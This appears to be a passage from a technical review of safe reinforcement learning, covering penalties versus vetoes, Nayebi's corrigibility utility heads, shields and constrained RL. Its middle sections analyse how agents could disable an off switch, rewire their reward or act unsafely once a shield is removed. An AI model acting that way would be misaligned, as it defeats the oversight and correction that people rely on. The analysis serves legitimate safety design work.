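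At weight 100 the agent no longer deletes even the temporary files. B's scores add up to only 0.20, but that now takes 20 units off its total, while asking the owner takes off 4. The agent switches from B to D at a weight of 25. Raising the weights therefore makes A harder to choose, but it does not turn proportional penalties into a threshold veto, because it also magnifies small scores on actions that the veto would permit. A flat penalty avoids this problem. It still fails when A's task value is mistakenly entered as 100, as in the earlier example, unless the designer first clips task values at a fixed maximum.

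### A gate over many steps

So far each action has had a fixed value. In the water world, an action's value includes the reward the agent can earn afterwards, and this changes how a gate behaves. Balogh's Theorem 2 covers a simple version with two people, clean water and no fast task. The gate multiplies the whole value of the harmful action, including the later reward.

Suppose the agent's own task gives a reward of 1 per step, so that the discounted value of everything after the current step is about 31.2. Serving a request at the last moment adds 3, for a total of 34.2, while neglecting it for the agent's own task adds 1, for a total of 32.2. A gate of 0.5 on neglect, the harmful action, halves its value to 16.1. If neglect also brings a one-off reward J, the agent chooses it when 0.5 × (32.2 + J) exceeds 34.2, or when J is above about 36. With a gate of 0.01, J must reach 3,391, and with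 a gate of one in a million, about 34 million. The reward needed to override a gate g grows roughly as 1/g, but it is finite for any g above zero.

A permanent rise in the agent's own reward has a different effect because the agent returns to its own task after serving the request, so it benefits from the rise either way. When r is large, the future is worth about 14.5r. Neglecting the request gains the agent one extra r now, but the gate removes a fraction 1 − g of about 15.5r. The harmful action can therefore have the higher value only if g is above roughly 0.936. In Balogh's example, with a gate of 0.99 and an own reward of 10, neglecting the request is worth 189.56 and serving it is worth 184.48.

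A permanent rise in the agent's own reward, however large, therefore cannot override a gate of 0.9, but a single bonus of about 6 can. A designer who tests a gate only by scaling up the ordinary reward could easily miss this.

### Penalties when harm is uncertain

A penalty also has to be larger when the agent plans ahead. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 at each step and the discount factor is 0.95, long-run values can range from −20 to 20, so the penalty must exceed 40 to cover the worst case. At a discount factor of 0.99, it must exceed 200. If an action leads to harm only some of the time, the agent incurs the penalty only some of the time, so the penalty must be larger still.

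Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, combine both effects for tasks that end either in a goal or in an unsafe state. They ask how large the penalty at unsafe states must be for the best policy to make reaching them as unlikely as possible. In the usual case, their answer is

penalty > (R_max − R_min) · D / C,

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards. D, the diameter, is the longest time that any policy takes on average to finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choice of policy changes its chance of ending safely. It is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as outcomes become random.

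Roughly, a less safe policy can gain at most the reward range on each of D steps, where D is the diameter, while its extra probability of harm may be as small as C. With rewards between −1 and 0 and a diameter of 20, the penalty must exceed 20 if C is 1, and 200 if C is 0.1. A particular task may need a much smaller penalty, for example if the safest route is also the shortest. Setting the penalty far too high can also slow learning. Larger penalties did so in a small grid where the agent had to avoid lava and one move in four was random.

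*The Oversight Game* (2025) gives a similar bound for an AI agent that can ask a human for help. Asking and overseeing each reduce the reward, by a total of k per step when both happen. If every unsafe policy has a discounted probability of violation of at least η, a penalty above k/((1 − γ)η) makes every optimal policy safe, and the best safe policy is the one that loses the least reward to oversight. With k = 1, a discount factor γ of 0.95 and η = 0.01, the penalty must exceed 2,000. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves a related result for controllers, that any large enough penalty makes the optimal controllers both safe and as good as the constraint allows.

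In each of these bounds, the penalty must exceed the largest possible task gain divided by the smallest increase in harm that it has to deter. If that increase can be arbitrarily small, no finite penalty is large enough. This is how the failure of continuity in expected utility theory affects a designer who is choosing a penalty.

### Nayebi's five utility heads

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies the same idea to several safety objectives at once. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. In the simplest version of the paper's game, an assistant can wait for a person's approval, shut itself down, or act immediately, which disables its off switch. It also sends the person messages. Five separate functions, called utility heads, score the result.

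| Head | What it scores | Range | Weight in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Whether the assistant waits for approval | −1 or 1 | 10 |
| Switch access | Any change in the chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 | 8 |
| Truthfulness | Whether every message is true | −1 or 1 | 6 |
| Low impact | Any change in how achievable a set of other goals is | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness | −B to B | 1 |

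The assistant maximises the weighted sum of the five heads' scores. To find weights that put safety first, Nayebi takes a policy that sometimes misbehaves, corrects the misbehaviour, and asks how much the correction could reduce the scores of the lower-priority heads.

Suppose the assistant acts without approval. Waiting instead would raise deference from −1 to 1, a gain of 2α₁, where α₁ is the weight on deference. In the worst case, the same change makes a true message false, moves impact from 0 to −1 and moves task utility from B to −B. Waiting still wins if the gain exceeds these losses. The same comparison for lying and for avoidable impact gives three margins, all of which must be positive:

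Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₃ = |c|α₄ − 2Bα₅

Here c is the smallest nonzero harm that the low-impact head can register. Nayebi states these requirements as gaps between weights, and also requires each weight to be larger than the next. Switch access needs no separate margin because waiting never disables the switch. If |c| and α₅ are both 1, the last requirement becomes α₄ > 2B, which is Balogh's condition with B in place of M.

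With B = 1, c = −0.5 and the weights in the table, the margins are 20 − 12 − 5 − 2 = 1 for deference, 12 − 5 − 2 = 5 for truthfulness and 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 for low impact. If the heads are exact and planning is perfect, the best policy always waits, tells the truth and avoids unnecessary impact, and it pursues the task within those limits.

### When the heads are learned

Learned heads contain errors, and Nayebi bounds the damage. Let ε_model be the largest error in the total utility, and let ε_ctrl be how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best achievable expected utility. The probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or has avoidable impact is then at most

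(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model).

In the example, the first factor is 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, the combined error is 0.05 and the bound is 16%. The true failure rate may be much lower, but the theorem guarantees only that it is at most 16%.

An error of 0.01 is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because it applies to the weighted total. The weights add up to 30, so if every head can be wrong by the same amount, each must be accurate to about 0.0003. Multiplying all the weights by ten would widen the margins but also multiply the errors. Although the paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, the theorem requires a limit on the worst error in any situation, so a detector that is accurate on average but badly wrong in one rare case does not meet the requirement.

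The problem gets worse when small harms matter. If c is −0.01 instead of −0.5, α₄ must exceed 200 instead of 4, and the weights above it must rise too. Weights of 378, 300, 251, 250 and 1 satisfy all the conditions and leave margins of 2, 250 and 0.5. For the same combined error of 0.05, the bound is about 12.5%. But these weights add up to 1,180, so each head must be about 40 times as accurate to keep the model error at 0.01. If the heads are only as accurate as before, the bound rises above 100% and is uninformative.

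In the 2026 workshop version, Nayebi suggests rounding impact up to the next multiple of a chosen step. With a step of 0.5, a harm of 0.01 counts as 0.5, so a weight of 5 on low impact is enough again, but the assistant then treats a trivial side effect as seriously as a moderate one. Alternatively, Nayebi suggests ignoring impact below a tolerance, but an impact just above the tolerance can still receive a score close to zero, which brings back the original difficulty.

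Extending the guarantee to many rounds is harder still. Each margin must also exceed the largest loss that a safe choice now could cause in later rounds. In the first example, with a discount factor of 0.95, that loss is 1,140, while the largest margin is 5. According to Nayebi's appendix, larger weights solve this only when the discount factor is low, below 0.2 for c = −0.5. For higher discount factors, Nayebi proposes clipping rewards. The 0.2 limit itself looks too high, because the calculation increases the weight on low impact without accounting for the three weights that must stay above it. Including them lowers the limit to about 0.05.

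The failure bound also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term per round. At γ = 0.05, this factor is about 168,000 after five rounds, so the multi-round theorem offers little assurance for learned heads. Applying the safety heads as separate tests at each step, before considering the task, would prevent later rewards from outweighing them.

### What the no-go result excludes

Nayebi's combined utility is a weighted sum, and therefore a single number, although Nayebi describes it as lexicographic. It behaves like a priority order because task utility is bounded and every safety violation lowers the score from the corresponding head by at least a fixed amount. A head for the probability of a rare disaster would have no such minimum drop.

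This seems to conflict with the paper's opening result that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible across a certain class of environments. In these environments, shutting down gives zero reward forever, the agent can rewire its reward to receive more than twice the highest genuine reward at every later step, and some catastrophic states carry positive reward although people consider them terrible.

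Under these assumptions, an agent that expects positive reward from continuing won't shut itself down. It will rewire its reward if it can, and it will go through a catastrophe to reach a valuable enough resource.

The no-go result rules out relying on a reward that already favors the wrong things. It still allows a scalar that penalizes catastrophes or rewards waiting for approval, as Nayebi's weighted sum does. In the workshop version, Nayebi acknowledges that the utilities are "linearly combined" and argues that the gaps between the weights avoid the no-go result.

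However, the gaps do not remove the incentive to rewire. If an action could permanently replace the weighted sum with a number more than twice its maximum, an agent that maximised the resulting signal over a long enough future would take that action too. Nayebi's design has to prevent this by other means, such as fixing the heads in place and penalising changes to them. An agent that judged every plan by its present reward function would also have less reason to rewire, even if that function were a single scalar. The proof therefore supports protecting the reward and choosing it carefully, but it does not show that an agent needs several separate values.

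### Choosing between them when task reward is bounded

A scalar objective can reproduce a veto's choices exactly if the agent's task reward has a known limit and harm has a smallest size or probability worth deterring. The designer can enforce the reward limit by clipping, but the agent then treats all rewards above the limit as equal. For example, if the limit is 10, actions worth 15 and 50 both count as 10.

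The penalty depends on the limit holding for every value the agent computes, including mistaken ones, and on the designer having correctly estimated the smallest harm and the length of the task. A veto needs none of these numbers, but it does need the detector to put each action on the correct side of the 0.5 threshold. An error of 0.05 in A's data-loss score of 0.60 wouldn't change which side A falls on. An error that took the score below 0.5 would stop the veto from triggering, and would do the same to a flat penalty that uses the same detector and threshold.

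## How does blocking work while an agent learns and acts?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns what an action does by trying it. A penalty therefore discourages a harm only after the agent has caused it at least once, whereas a veto can stop it the first time. A shield sits between the agent and its environment and applies this veto. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields to reinforcement learning for tasks where the agent can avoid bad states with certainty. Recent work deals with tasks where some risk is unavoidable or the risks are unknown beforehand.

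### Computing which actions to block

The designer first writes down a safety property, such as "the agent never enters the lava", and builds a model of the environment. The model lists the states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each possible next state. It can leave out anything irrelevant to the property.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, provide software for the remaining steps. It computes a risk for every state s and action a:

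risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′).

The sum runs over the next states s′. P is the probability of reaching s′, and V(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation any policy can achieve from there. The safety critic in *Recovery RL* instead predicts harm under the agent's current policy. A risk computed from the safest possible continuation doesn't become outdated as the agent learns, but it leaves out the risks the agent will choose to take later.

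The shield permits every action whose risk is at or below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits those with the lowest risk. A pre-shield applies a mask before the agent chooses, so the agent can pick only permitted actions. A post-shield lets the agent propose any action and replaces a forbidden proposal with a permitted one. The replacement might be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the permitted action that the agent values most. Replacement works with any learning algorithm, but masking requires one that accepts masks.

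Pranger and Könighofer tested pre-shields in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In one world, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a 0.1 chance of slipping sideways. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. With risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shields kept the agent away from the edge, and it earned high rewards early in training with only a few falls. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In a second world, where an opponent patrols the grid, the shield used a threshold of 0 and assumed that the opponent would always make the worst possible move. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to evade the opponent reliably.

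These tests gave shielding an advantage because the software generated each model from the same description as the world, so the model was exactly right. They covered only five runs per setting. The software has to list every state individually, which restricts it to small worlds.

### How far ahead a detector has to look

In Balogh's water world, a delay that harmed nobody at first left only harmful options one step later. V accounts for such cases in the risk formula. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent has two hours before the disk is full and needs both to delete the temporary files. If it waits for an hour, it can only delete the old backups, with a 60% chance of losing data, or let the disk fill up, with a 90% chance of a crash. V is therefore 0.60 after the wait, and so is the risk of waiting. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector that looks two hours ahead blocks the wait while the safe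 option is still available, but one that scores only the next hour permits it.

Physical systems have many such points of no return. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) studies a simulated drone and a cart that balances a pole. Once the pole leans too far and too fast, no push on the cart can save it. Doing nothing also lets the pole fall, so a shield cannot use inaction as its fallback.

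How far ahead a shield needs to look depends on the task. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, varied the lookahead of a shield with a 5% risk threshold. In their crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and one that gives more reward but can end in an unsafe state, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In their gravity task, the agent visits checkpoints close to a gravity well without crashing into it.

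| Lookahead in steps | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe runs | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, a lookahead of 75 steps was no better than one of 6. A designer who tested only lookaheads up to 75 there could wrongly conclude that lookahead makes no difference. In the gravity task, each increase in lookahead improved safety somewhat but also reduced reward somewhat.

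### Why small permitted risks add up

Risks that a shield permits one at a time accumulate, like the hundred 1% risks in the earlier example. If an agent takes twenty independent actions, each with a 4% risk of disaster, every action passes a 5% threshold, but the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. The shield calculated each 4% as if the agent would act as safely as possible afterwards, but the agent then took another risk.

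Lowering the threshold to about 0.26% would keep the total risk for twenty actions at 5%. But that requires knowing the number of actions in advance, and it would block an otherwise careful agent from taking a single 4% risk that it needs to take.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) showed that a shield can fail when it applies a threshold to each action separately. In a power-management task with a 1% limit on the chance of reaching a bad state during a run, one agent reached a bad state in 47.9% of runs without a shield. Adding the per-action shield did not change that rate, because it permitted practically everything the agent proposed.

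They also proved that no shield of the usual kind can enforce a nonzero limit on total risk without interfering with some agents that already meet it. Suppose a coin flip sends an agent to one of two servers, where it can delete or keep the data, and the limit on the chance of data loss is 50%. An agent that would delete the data only on the first server meets the limit, and so does one that would delete it only on the second. To avoid interfering with either agent, the shield has to permit deletion on both servers. But then it also permits an agent that would delete the data on both, which always causes data loss. The shield can't tell these agents apart because it sees only what an agent does on the server it reaches, not what it would have done on the other. This problem disappears when the limit is zero, because any deletion then breaks the limit by itself.

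A shield therefore has to assume something about the paths that the agent did not take. Heck and colleagues define two shields that each keep a running total: an optimistic one, which assumes the safest behaviour on those paths, and a pessimistic one, which assumes the riskiest.

An example from the paper shows their effect on a single path. An agent passes three points. At each of the first two, it can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. At the third, a 10% risk is unavoidable. The total risk is 10% if the agent chooses both safe actions and 27.1% if it takes every risk. Suppose the limit is 20%.

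The optimistic shield lets the agent add up to 10 percentage points to the minimum. Taking the first risk adds 9 points, so the shield permits it. Taking the second would add another 8.1, so the shield blocks it. The pessimistic shield permits a risk only once the agent is at least 7.1 points below the maximum. It blocks the first risk, which lowers the total by 8.1 points, and then permits the second. The total is 19% with either shield.

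The optimistic shield permits deletion on both servers, so the total risk can reach 100%. The pessimistic shield blocks deletion on both, although permitting it on one would be safe.

Heck and colleagues therefore build less restrictive shields from records of what an agent tried to do. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions. They then go through the recorded choices one at a time and permit each one if the worst agent that could pass the enlarged shield would still meet the limit. The order matters, because permitting deletion on the first server uses up the allowance for the second. Updates have to wait until a run has ended, because a mid-run update could permit deletion on whichever server the agent reached, which would bring back the original problem.

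In the power-management task, a shield constructed this way reduced the failure rate from 47.9% to the 1.0% limit and permitted 79% of the agent's choices. A strict shield, which tolerates no avoidable risk, permitted nearly as many (77%). The difference was much larger for a reward-seeking agent in a drone-delivery task with a limit of 20%, where the constructed shield permitted 66% of choices and the strict one 21%. For a drone that acted at random, the constructed shield permitted no more choices than the strict one.

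### Giving the agent a risk budget

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) limits total risk by giving the agent a budget to carry through the run. With every action, the agent also assigns a remaining budget to each possible next state. A state that violates the safety property uses a budget of 1, or 100%. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each next state, must not exceed the current budget.

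Suppose the agent starts with 5% and proposes an action with a 4% chance of immediate disaster. If v is the budget left when no disaster follows, the rule requires

0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × v ≤ 0.05,

so v can be at most about 1.04%. The shield permits this action but blocks a second one like it. An agent that never takes the 4% risk can spend its 5% elsewhere. The budget in each state must also be at least as large as the lowest risk achievable there, so the agent can always find a permitted action and does not need a separate fallback.

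Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe ones, provided its model is correct and its estimate of the lowest achievable risk is exact. This is consistent with the impossibility proof because their agent gives the shield more information. Before the coin flip, the agent has to divide its 50% budget between the two servers, which commits it even on the path it will not take. It can assign 100% to one server and 0% to the other, but not 100% to both.

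### What a shield can guarantee when the risks are learned

In most real tasks nobody knows the transition probabilities, so a shield has to rely on data. Its guarantee depends on how it uses that data.

| Source of the risk scores | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Known model, threshold per action | Each permitted action leaves a continuation with risk below the threshold, except when the fallback applies | The model is correct |
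| Known model, limit on the whole run | Total risk stays below the limit | The model is correct, and some policy meets the limit |
| Probability ranges estimated from samples, with a risk budget | Total risk stays below the limit, with a chosen confidence such as 95% | Enough samples of every relevant action, and some knowledge of which transitions are possible |
| Model updated from the agent's own experience | No fixed limit on total risk during learning | The possible transitions are known, and the agent keeps visiting the ones that matter |
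| Learned classifier or safety critic | None in general | The training situations resemble those that the agent will meet |

An action that caused no harm in 100 trials may still be risky, since a standard 95% confidence interval for its probability of harm extends up to 3.6%. After 1,000 harmless trials, the interval extends up to 0.37%. The simplest way to use the data, treating observed frequencies as the true probabilities, would put the risk at zero in both cases. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead compute a confidence interval for every transition probability and build the shield for the worst probabilities within those intervals. Their intervals are wider than the standard ones because all of them together must hold with 95% confidence.

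They compared shields built on observed frequencies with shields built on the ranges in media streaming, a grid world and a version of Pac-Man, using 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. The frequency-based shields earned good rewards but often failed to meet the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. The range-based shields met the limit, and their rewards approached those of a shield with the true model as the number of samples grew. With too few samples in a slippery version of Pac-Man, the ranges were so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit. Each safety estimate came from 15 evaluation runs, averaged over three random seeds. That is enough to expose large failures but not to confirm a limit of a few per cent, so the assurance of safety comes mainly from the proof.

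The sampling must also happen somewhere safe, because it includes the dangerous actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a simulator. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the agent has to learn in the real environment, where it knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their system estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. For example, if an action's risk is estimated at 10% to 30% and the threshold is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and permits it.

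Each configuration was run 100 times. In the gravity task, the final policy crashed in about 4% of runs with the adaptive shield, 4.5% with a shield that used the true probabilities, and 99.2% without a shield. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the adaptive shield's final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of runs, above the 5% threshold. The other plane moves at random, so the agent needed more data to learn its behaviour, and the shield mostly had to fall back on actions close to the least risky one.

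An agent cannot sample every state in a continuous state space. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) assumes that transition probabilities are a linear combination of known features with unknown weights, so data from one state help estimate transitions from others. The method estimates a set of states in which the agent can remain for a fixed number of steps with high probability. The basic guarantee covers the evaluation of one set chosen in advance. In practice, one would want a shield that reuses the same data to search for a better set and updates itself repeatedly, which the guarantee does not automatically cover.

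A learned classifier or safety critic does not need an explicit model. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues first train a safety policy in simulation, along with critics that predict how long it needs to return to a safe region and how close it will come to failure. A second policy then learns to reach goals. The safety policy takes over whenever the predicted recovery, judged by the worst 10% of predicted outcomes, takes too long or comes too close to failure. On the cart, it took over when the predicted recovery time reached 70 steps and gave control back only when it fell below 30.

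Across 12 training runs of 500,000 steps on the cart, the agent made between 0 and 27 mistakes per run. It reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an unprotected agent, partly because some goals lay near the ends of the track. Across nine runs with the drone, the agent made at most 7 mistakes per run and reached almost as many goals as the unprotected one. With both switching thresholds set to 30 on the cart, the agent made no mistakes but reached few goals.

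All the mistakes on the cart under the 70/30 setting happened after the safety policy had taken over. The critics had detected the danger, but too late. In a typical failure, they disagreed strongly beforehand, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in such situations. Results also varied with the initial training. One safety policy allowed no mistakes in three runs, while the worst allowed more than 25 in a single run. A designer could also switch to the safety policy early when the critics disagree, though this would add false alarms.

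### What the agent learns when its actions are replaced

A shield changes the experience the agent learns from. If the shield masks forbidden actions, the agent knows which actions are unavailable. If it instead replaces a forbidden action with a safe one, the agent may not be told, and it then credits the action it proposed with the reward for the safe one.

If a car's shield reduces any proposed speed above 50 km/h to 50, proposals of 60 and 100 lead to the same speed and the same reward, so the agent can't learn that 60 is closer to acceptable. If the best speed is 40, an agent that proposes 100 also gets no sign that it should go lower, because a slightly lower proposal still results in 50. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) use the term "action aliasing" for cases where many unsafe proposals lead to one safe action.

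One way to include the shield is to hide it in the environment, so the agent has to infer its effect from rewards. Another is to make it the last layer of the policy, so the learning algorithm can calculate how a change in the proposal affects the executed action. For proposals above 50, this calculated effect is exactly zero, so it doesn't show the algorithm how to improve the proposal. With a hidden shield, the agent's estimate of value should also be flat there, but errors in the estimate can leave a slope that helps the agent change its proposal.

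The best achievable reward is the same with a hidden shield as with a built-in one. For a common class of algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution, the two shields also produce identical updates. For algorithms that propose one definite action, the hidden shield often did better in tests, and agents with the built-in shield sometimes failed to learn at all.

The usual remedy is to penalise the agent for being blocked, in proportion to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With a weight of 0.01, the car's agent loses 1 for proposing 60 and 25 for proposing 100, so it has a reason to propose lower values. The shield already prevents harm, so the penalty only has to be large enough to make the agent's proposals informative again.

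Markgraf and colleagues tested penalties in four tasks, with seven training runs per setting. For the algorithm that samples its actions, penalties clearly improved results in balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, and slightly improved them in managing a building's energy. Penalties slightly worsened results in a navigation task, where the best route passes close to obstacles. With the hidden shield, large penalties also considerably worsened results in the pendulum task. Similar corrections made the built-in shield competitive for algorithms that propose one definite action, but training took 3 to 12 times as long as with a hidden shield.

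### Exploration lost to caution

A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show that an action is safe. At first the shield has little data on any action, so it estimates high risks. It then blocks unfamiliar actions, so the agent never tries them and the estimates stay high.

Brorholt and colleagues respond by letting the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose at random from all actions. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent tended to stop exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route. It then missed better routes in the gravity task and in another task where it has to walk around a predator. However, letting the agent ignore the shield leaves those 5% of steps unprotected.

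A more cautious shield did not always make the final policy safer. In the aircraft task, the robust shield kept the agent on an imperfect early route because the shield had more data there, while an optimistic shield let the agent look for alternatives. Updating the shield more often could also make results worse. In the predator task, updating it every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the average reward from 5.27 to −10.74 and raised the share of unsafe runs from 4.5% to 9.7%. Each update changes which actions the agent can take, so the agent has to adapt its policy.

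### Removing the shield

An agent that performs safely behind a shield has not necessarily learned to act safely. In an illustration by Markgraf and colleagues, a quadrotor's policy trained with a hidden shield settled on proposing actions outside the safe set. The shield corrected these actions each time, so the agent was not penalized for them. Without the shield, the quadrotor would execute them, just as the car would drive at 100.

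An agent trained with a mask that stops it from deleting backups never learns what follows when one is deleted, so it guesses the action's value from the deletions it was allowed to make. If the guess is high, the agent will delete backups as soon as the mask is gone. Penalties for being blocked should reduce the danger under replacement, because they shift the agent's proposals towards safe actions, but only in situations that came up during training.

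The danger may also grow if the agent keeps learning after it loses its shield. In the gravity task, the unshielded agent crashed in 99.2% of runs despite a strong penalty for crashing throughout its training, because the more frequent rewards for reaching checkpoints outweighed the penalty. An agent that kept learning from the same rewards without its shield would have the same incentive to approach the well.

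## How are the weights of penalising detectors set in constrained reinforcement learning?

An agent keeps causing harm if its penalty is too small, as happened in the gravity task. Constrained reinforcement learning automatically raises or lowers each penalty until the agent's behaviour meets the designer's limits.

### Costs, limits and multipliers

Constrained reinforcement learning usually starts with a constrained Markov decision process, which adds one or more costs, each with a limit, to the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities of an ordinary Markov decision process. A cost can be a count, such as the number of collisions, or the score from a learned harm detector.

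Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, Jᵢ(π) its expected total of cost i, and dᵢ the limit on that cost. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i.

Most algorithms fold the limits into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σ λᵢ · (Jᵢ(π) − dᵢ).

Each multiplier λᵢ is a price per unit of cost i. While the multipliers stay fixed, as Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) explain in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, the agent faces an ordinary task whose reward already has the weighted costs subtracted. The difference from a hand-set penalty is that the algorithm keeps changing the prices. After each episode or batch of experience, it applies

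λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η · (Jᵢ − dᵢ)),

where η is a step size. A multiplier rises while its cost is over the limit and falls while its cost is under it, but never drops below zero.

### A price for deleting backups

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Deleting old backups gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 1. Deleting temporary files gives a reward of 6 and a cost of 0. The average cost may not exceed 0.1. If the agent deletes backups a fraction p of the time, its average reward is 6 + 4p and its average cost is p. It maximises its average reward within the limit by deleting backups a tenth of the time, which gives 6.4.

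With a weight of λ, deleting backups is worth 10 − λ. The agent always deletes them if λ is below 4 and never does if λ is above 4. The right weight is therefore 4, but at that weight the agent is indifferent between the two actions, so it has no reason to delete backups 10% of the time rather than 0% or 100%.

The update rule gets the right proportion by overshooting. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0 and the step size is 1. Each deletion of backups raises the multiplier by 0.9, and each deletion of temporary files lowers it by 0.1. The agent deletes backups five times in a row, which raises the multiplier to 4.5, and then deletes temporary files as the multiplier falls. If the agent chooses temporary files whenever the two options tie, it deletes backups again when the multiplier reaches 3.9. That raises the multiplier to 4.8, and nine rounds of deleting temporary files bring it back to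 3.9. This cycle repeats, so the agent deletes backups in one round out of ten, as intended.

A smaller step keeps the penalty weight steadier but lets the agent do more harm at the start. With a step of 0.1, the weight eventually stays between 3.99 and 4.08, but the agent deletes backups 45 times before the weight first passes 4.

A veto would have prevented all of these deletions, while the limit on the average permits the early excess and one deletion in ten after that.

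### When the right prices exist

In this example, the highest value of the Lagrangian is 10 − 0.9λ when the weight λ is below 4 and 6 + 0.1λ when it is above 4. This highest value is smallest at λ = 4, where both expressions equal 6.4. The best reward within the limit is also 6.4, so the duality gap, which is the difference between these two quantities, is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero in general if rewards and costs are bounded, some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition), and the agent is free to use any policy, including random ones. The proof uses the fact that, for any two policies, there is always a third whose reward and costs are any chosen average of theirs. The trade-off curve between reward and cost therefore has no dents that a weighted sum would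 miss. This is also why, in the earlier example, a mixture of deleting backups and deleting temporary files beat compressing the backups.

A neural network cannot represent every policy, so the researchers also bounded the loss from using one. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the loss is at most

(B₀ + λB) · ε / (1 − γ)

for a single limit, where B₀ and B are the largest reward and cost, γ is the discount factor, and λ is the multiplier for a slightly tightened limit. In the disk example, with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 1.4 out of a discounted total of 640. That is small, but Paternain and colleagues add that most networks in use output only the mean and sometimes the spread of a distribution over actions, which may not be flexible enough for the bound to apply.

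The theorem also assumes one fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the agent must meet its limit across a range of possible transition probabilities. The gap is zero when the range shrinks to a single value and positive otherwise. Mixing policies no longer simply averages their results, because the worst environment may differ between policies. A designer who wants protection against model uncertainty therefore can't count on any set of multipliers to give the best policy.

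### Prices that have to keep moving

Even with a duality gap of zero, an algorithm that finds the right multipliers may not have found a good policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent that monitors two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each, and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them, which it has to pass through to get from one region to the other. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the middle point as often as it can. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that multiplier's region permanently. If both equal 1, every policy gets the same score, so maximising the score doesn't pick out the right one.

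This affects when training can stop. In the disk example, an engineer who saves the policy while the multiplier is 4.8 gets an agent that never deletes backups, and one who saves it at 3.9 gets an agent that always does. Neither agent both meets the limit and earns 6.4. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead include the current multipliers in the agent's state, train it to respond well to any values, and keep updating the multipliers after training. They prove that the long-run average then meets every limit with probability one if Slater's condition holds, costs are bounded and the agent's experience gives unbiased estimates of them. In a larger version with four regions, which required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 test runs met the requirements.

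The multiplier on a detector's penalty equals the step size times the accumulated excess of past costs over the limit. It can keep tracking this excess after deployment only if something continues to measure the costs.

One could also save many policies from training and draw one at random each time. This recovers the right mixture, but storing so many large networks is impractical.

### What an average hides

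A limit on average cost also doesn't control how harm is spread across runs. *Saute RL* (2022) compares several methods on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards. A multiplier method had an average cost of 13.72, but a tenth of its runs had costs of 48 or more, and the worst 1% had costs of at least 83. An agent trained with no constraint had a higher average, 19.88, but a lower threshold for its worst 1%, 68. The paper's own method includes the remaining safety budget in the agent's state and is designed to keep nearly every run within that budget. Its average cost was 0.22, and at least 99% of its runs had zero cost. Its task score was only slightly lower, at 2.81 against 2.91.

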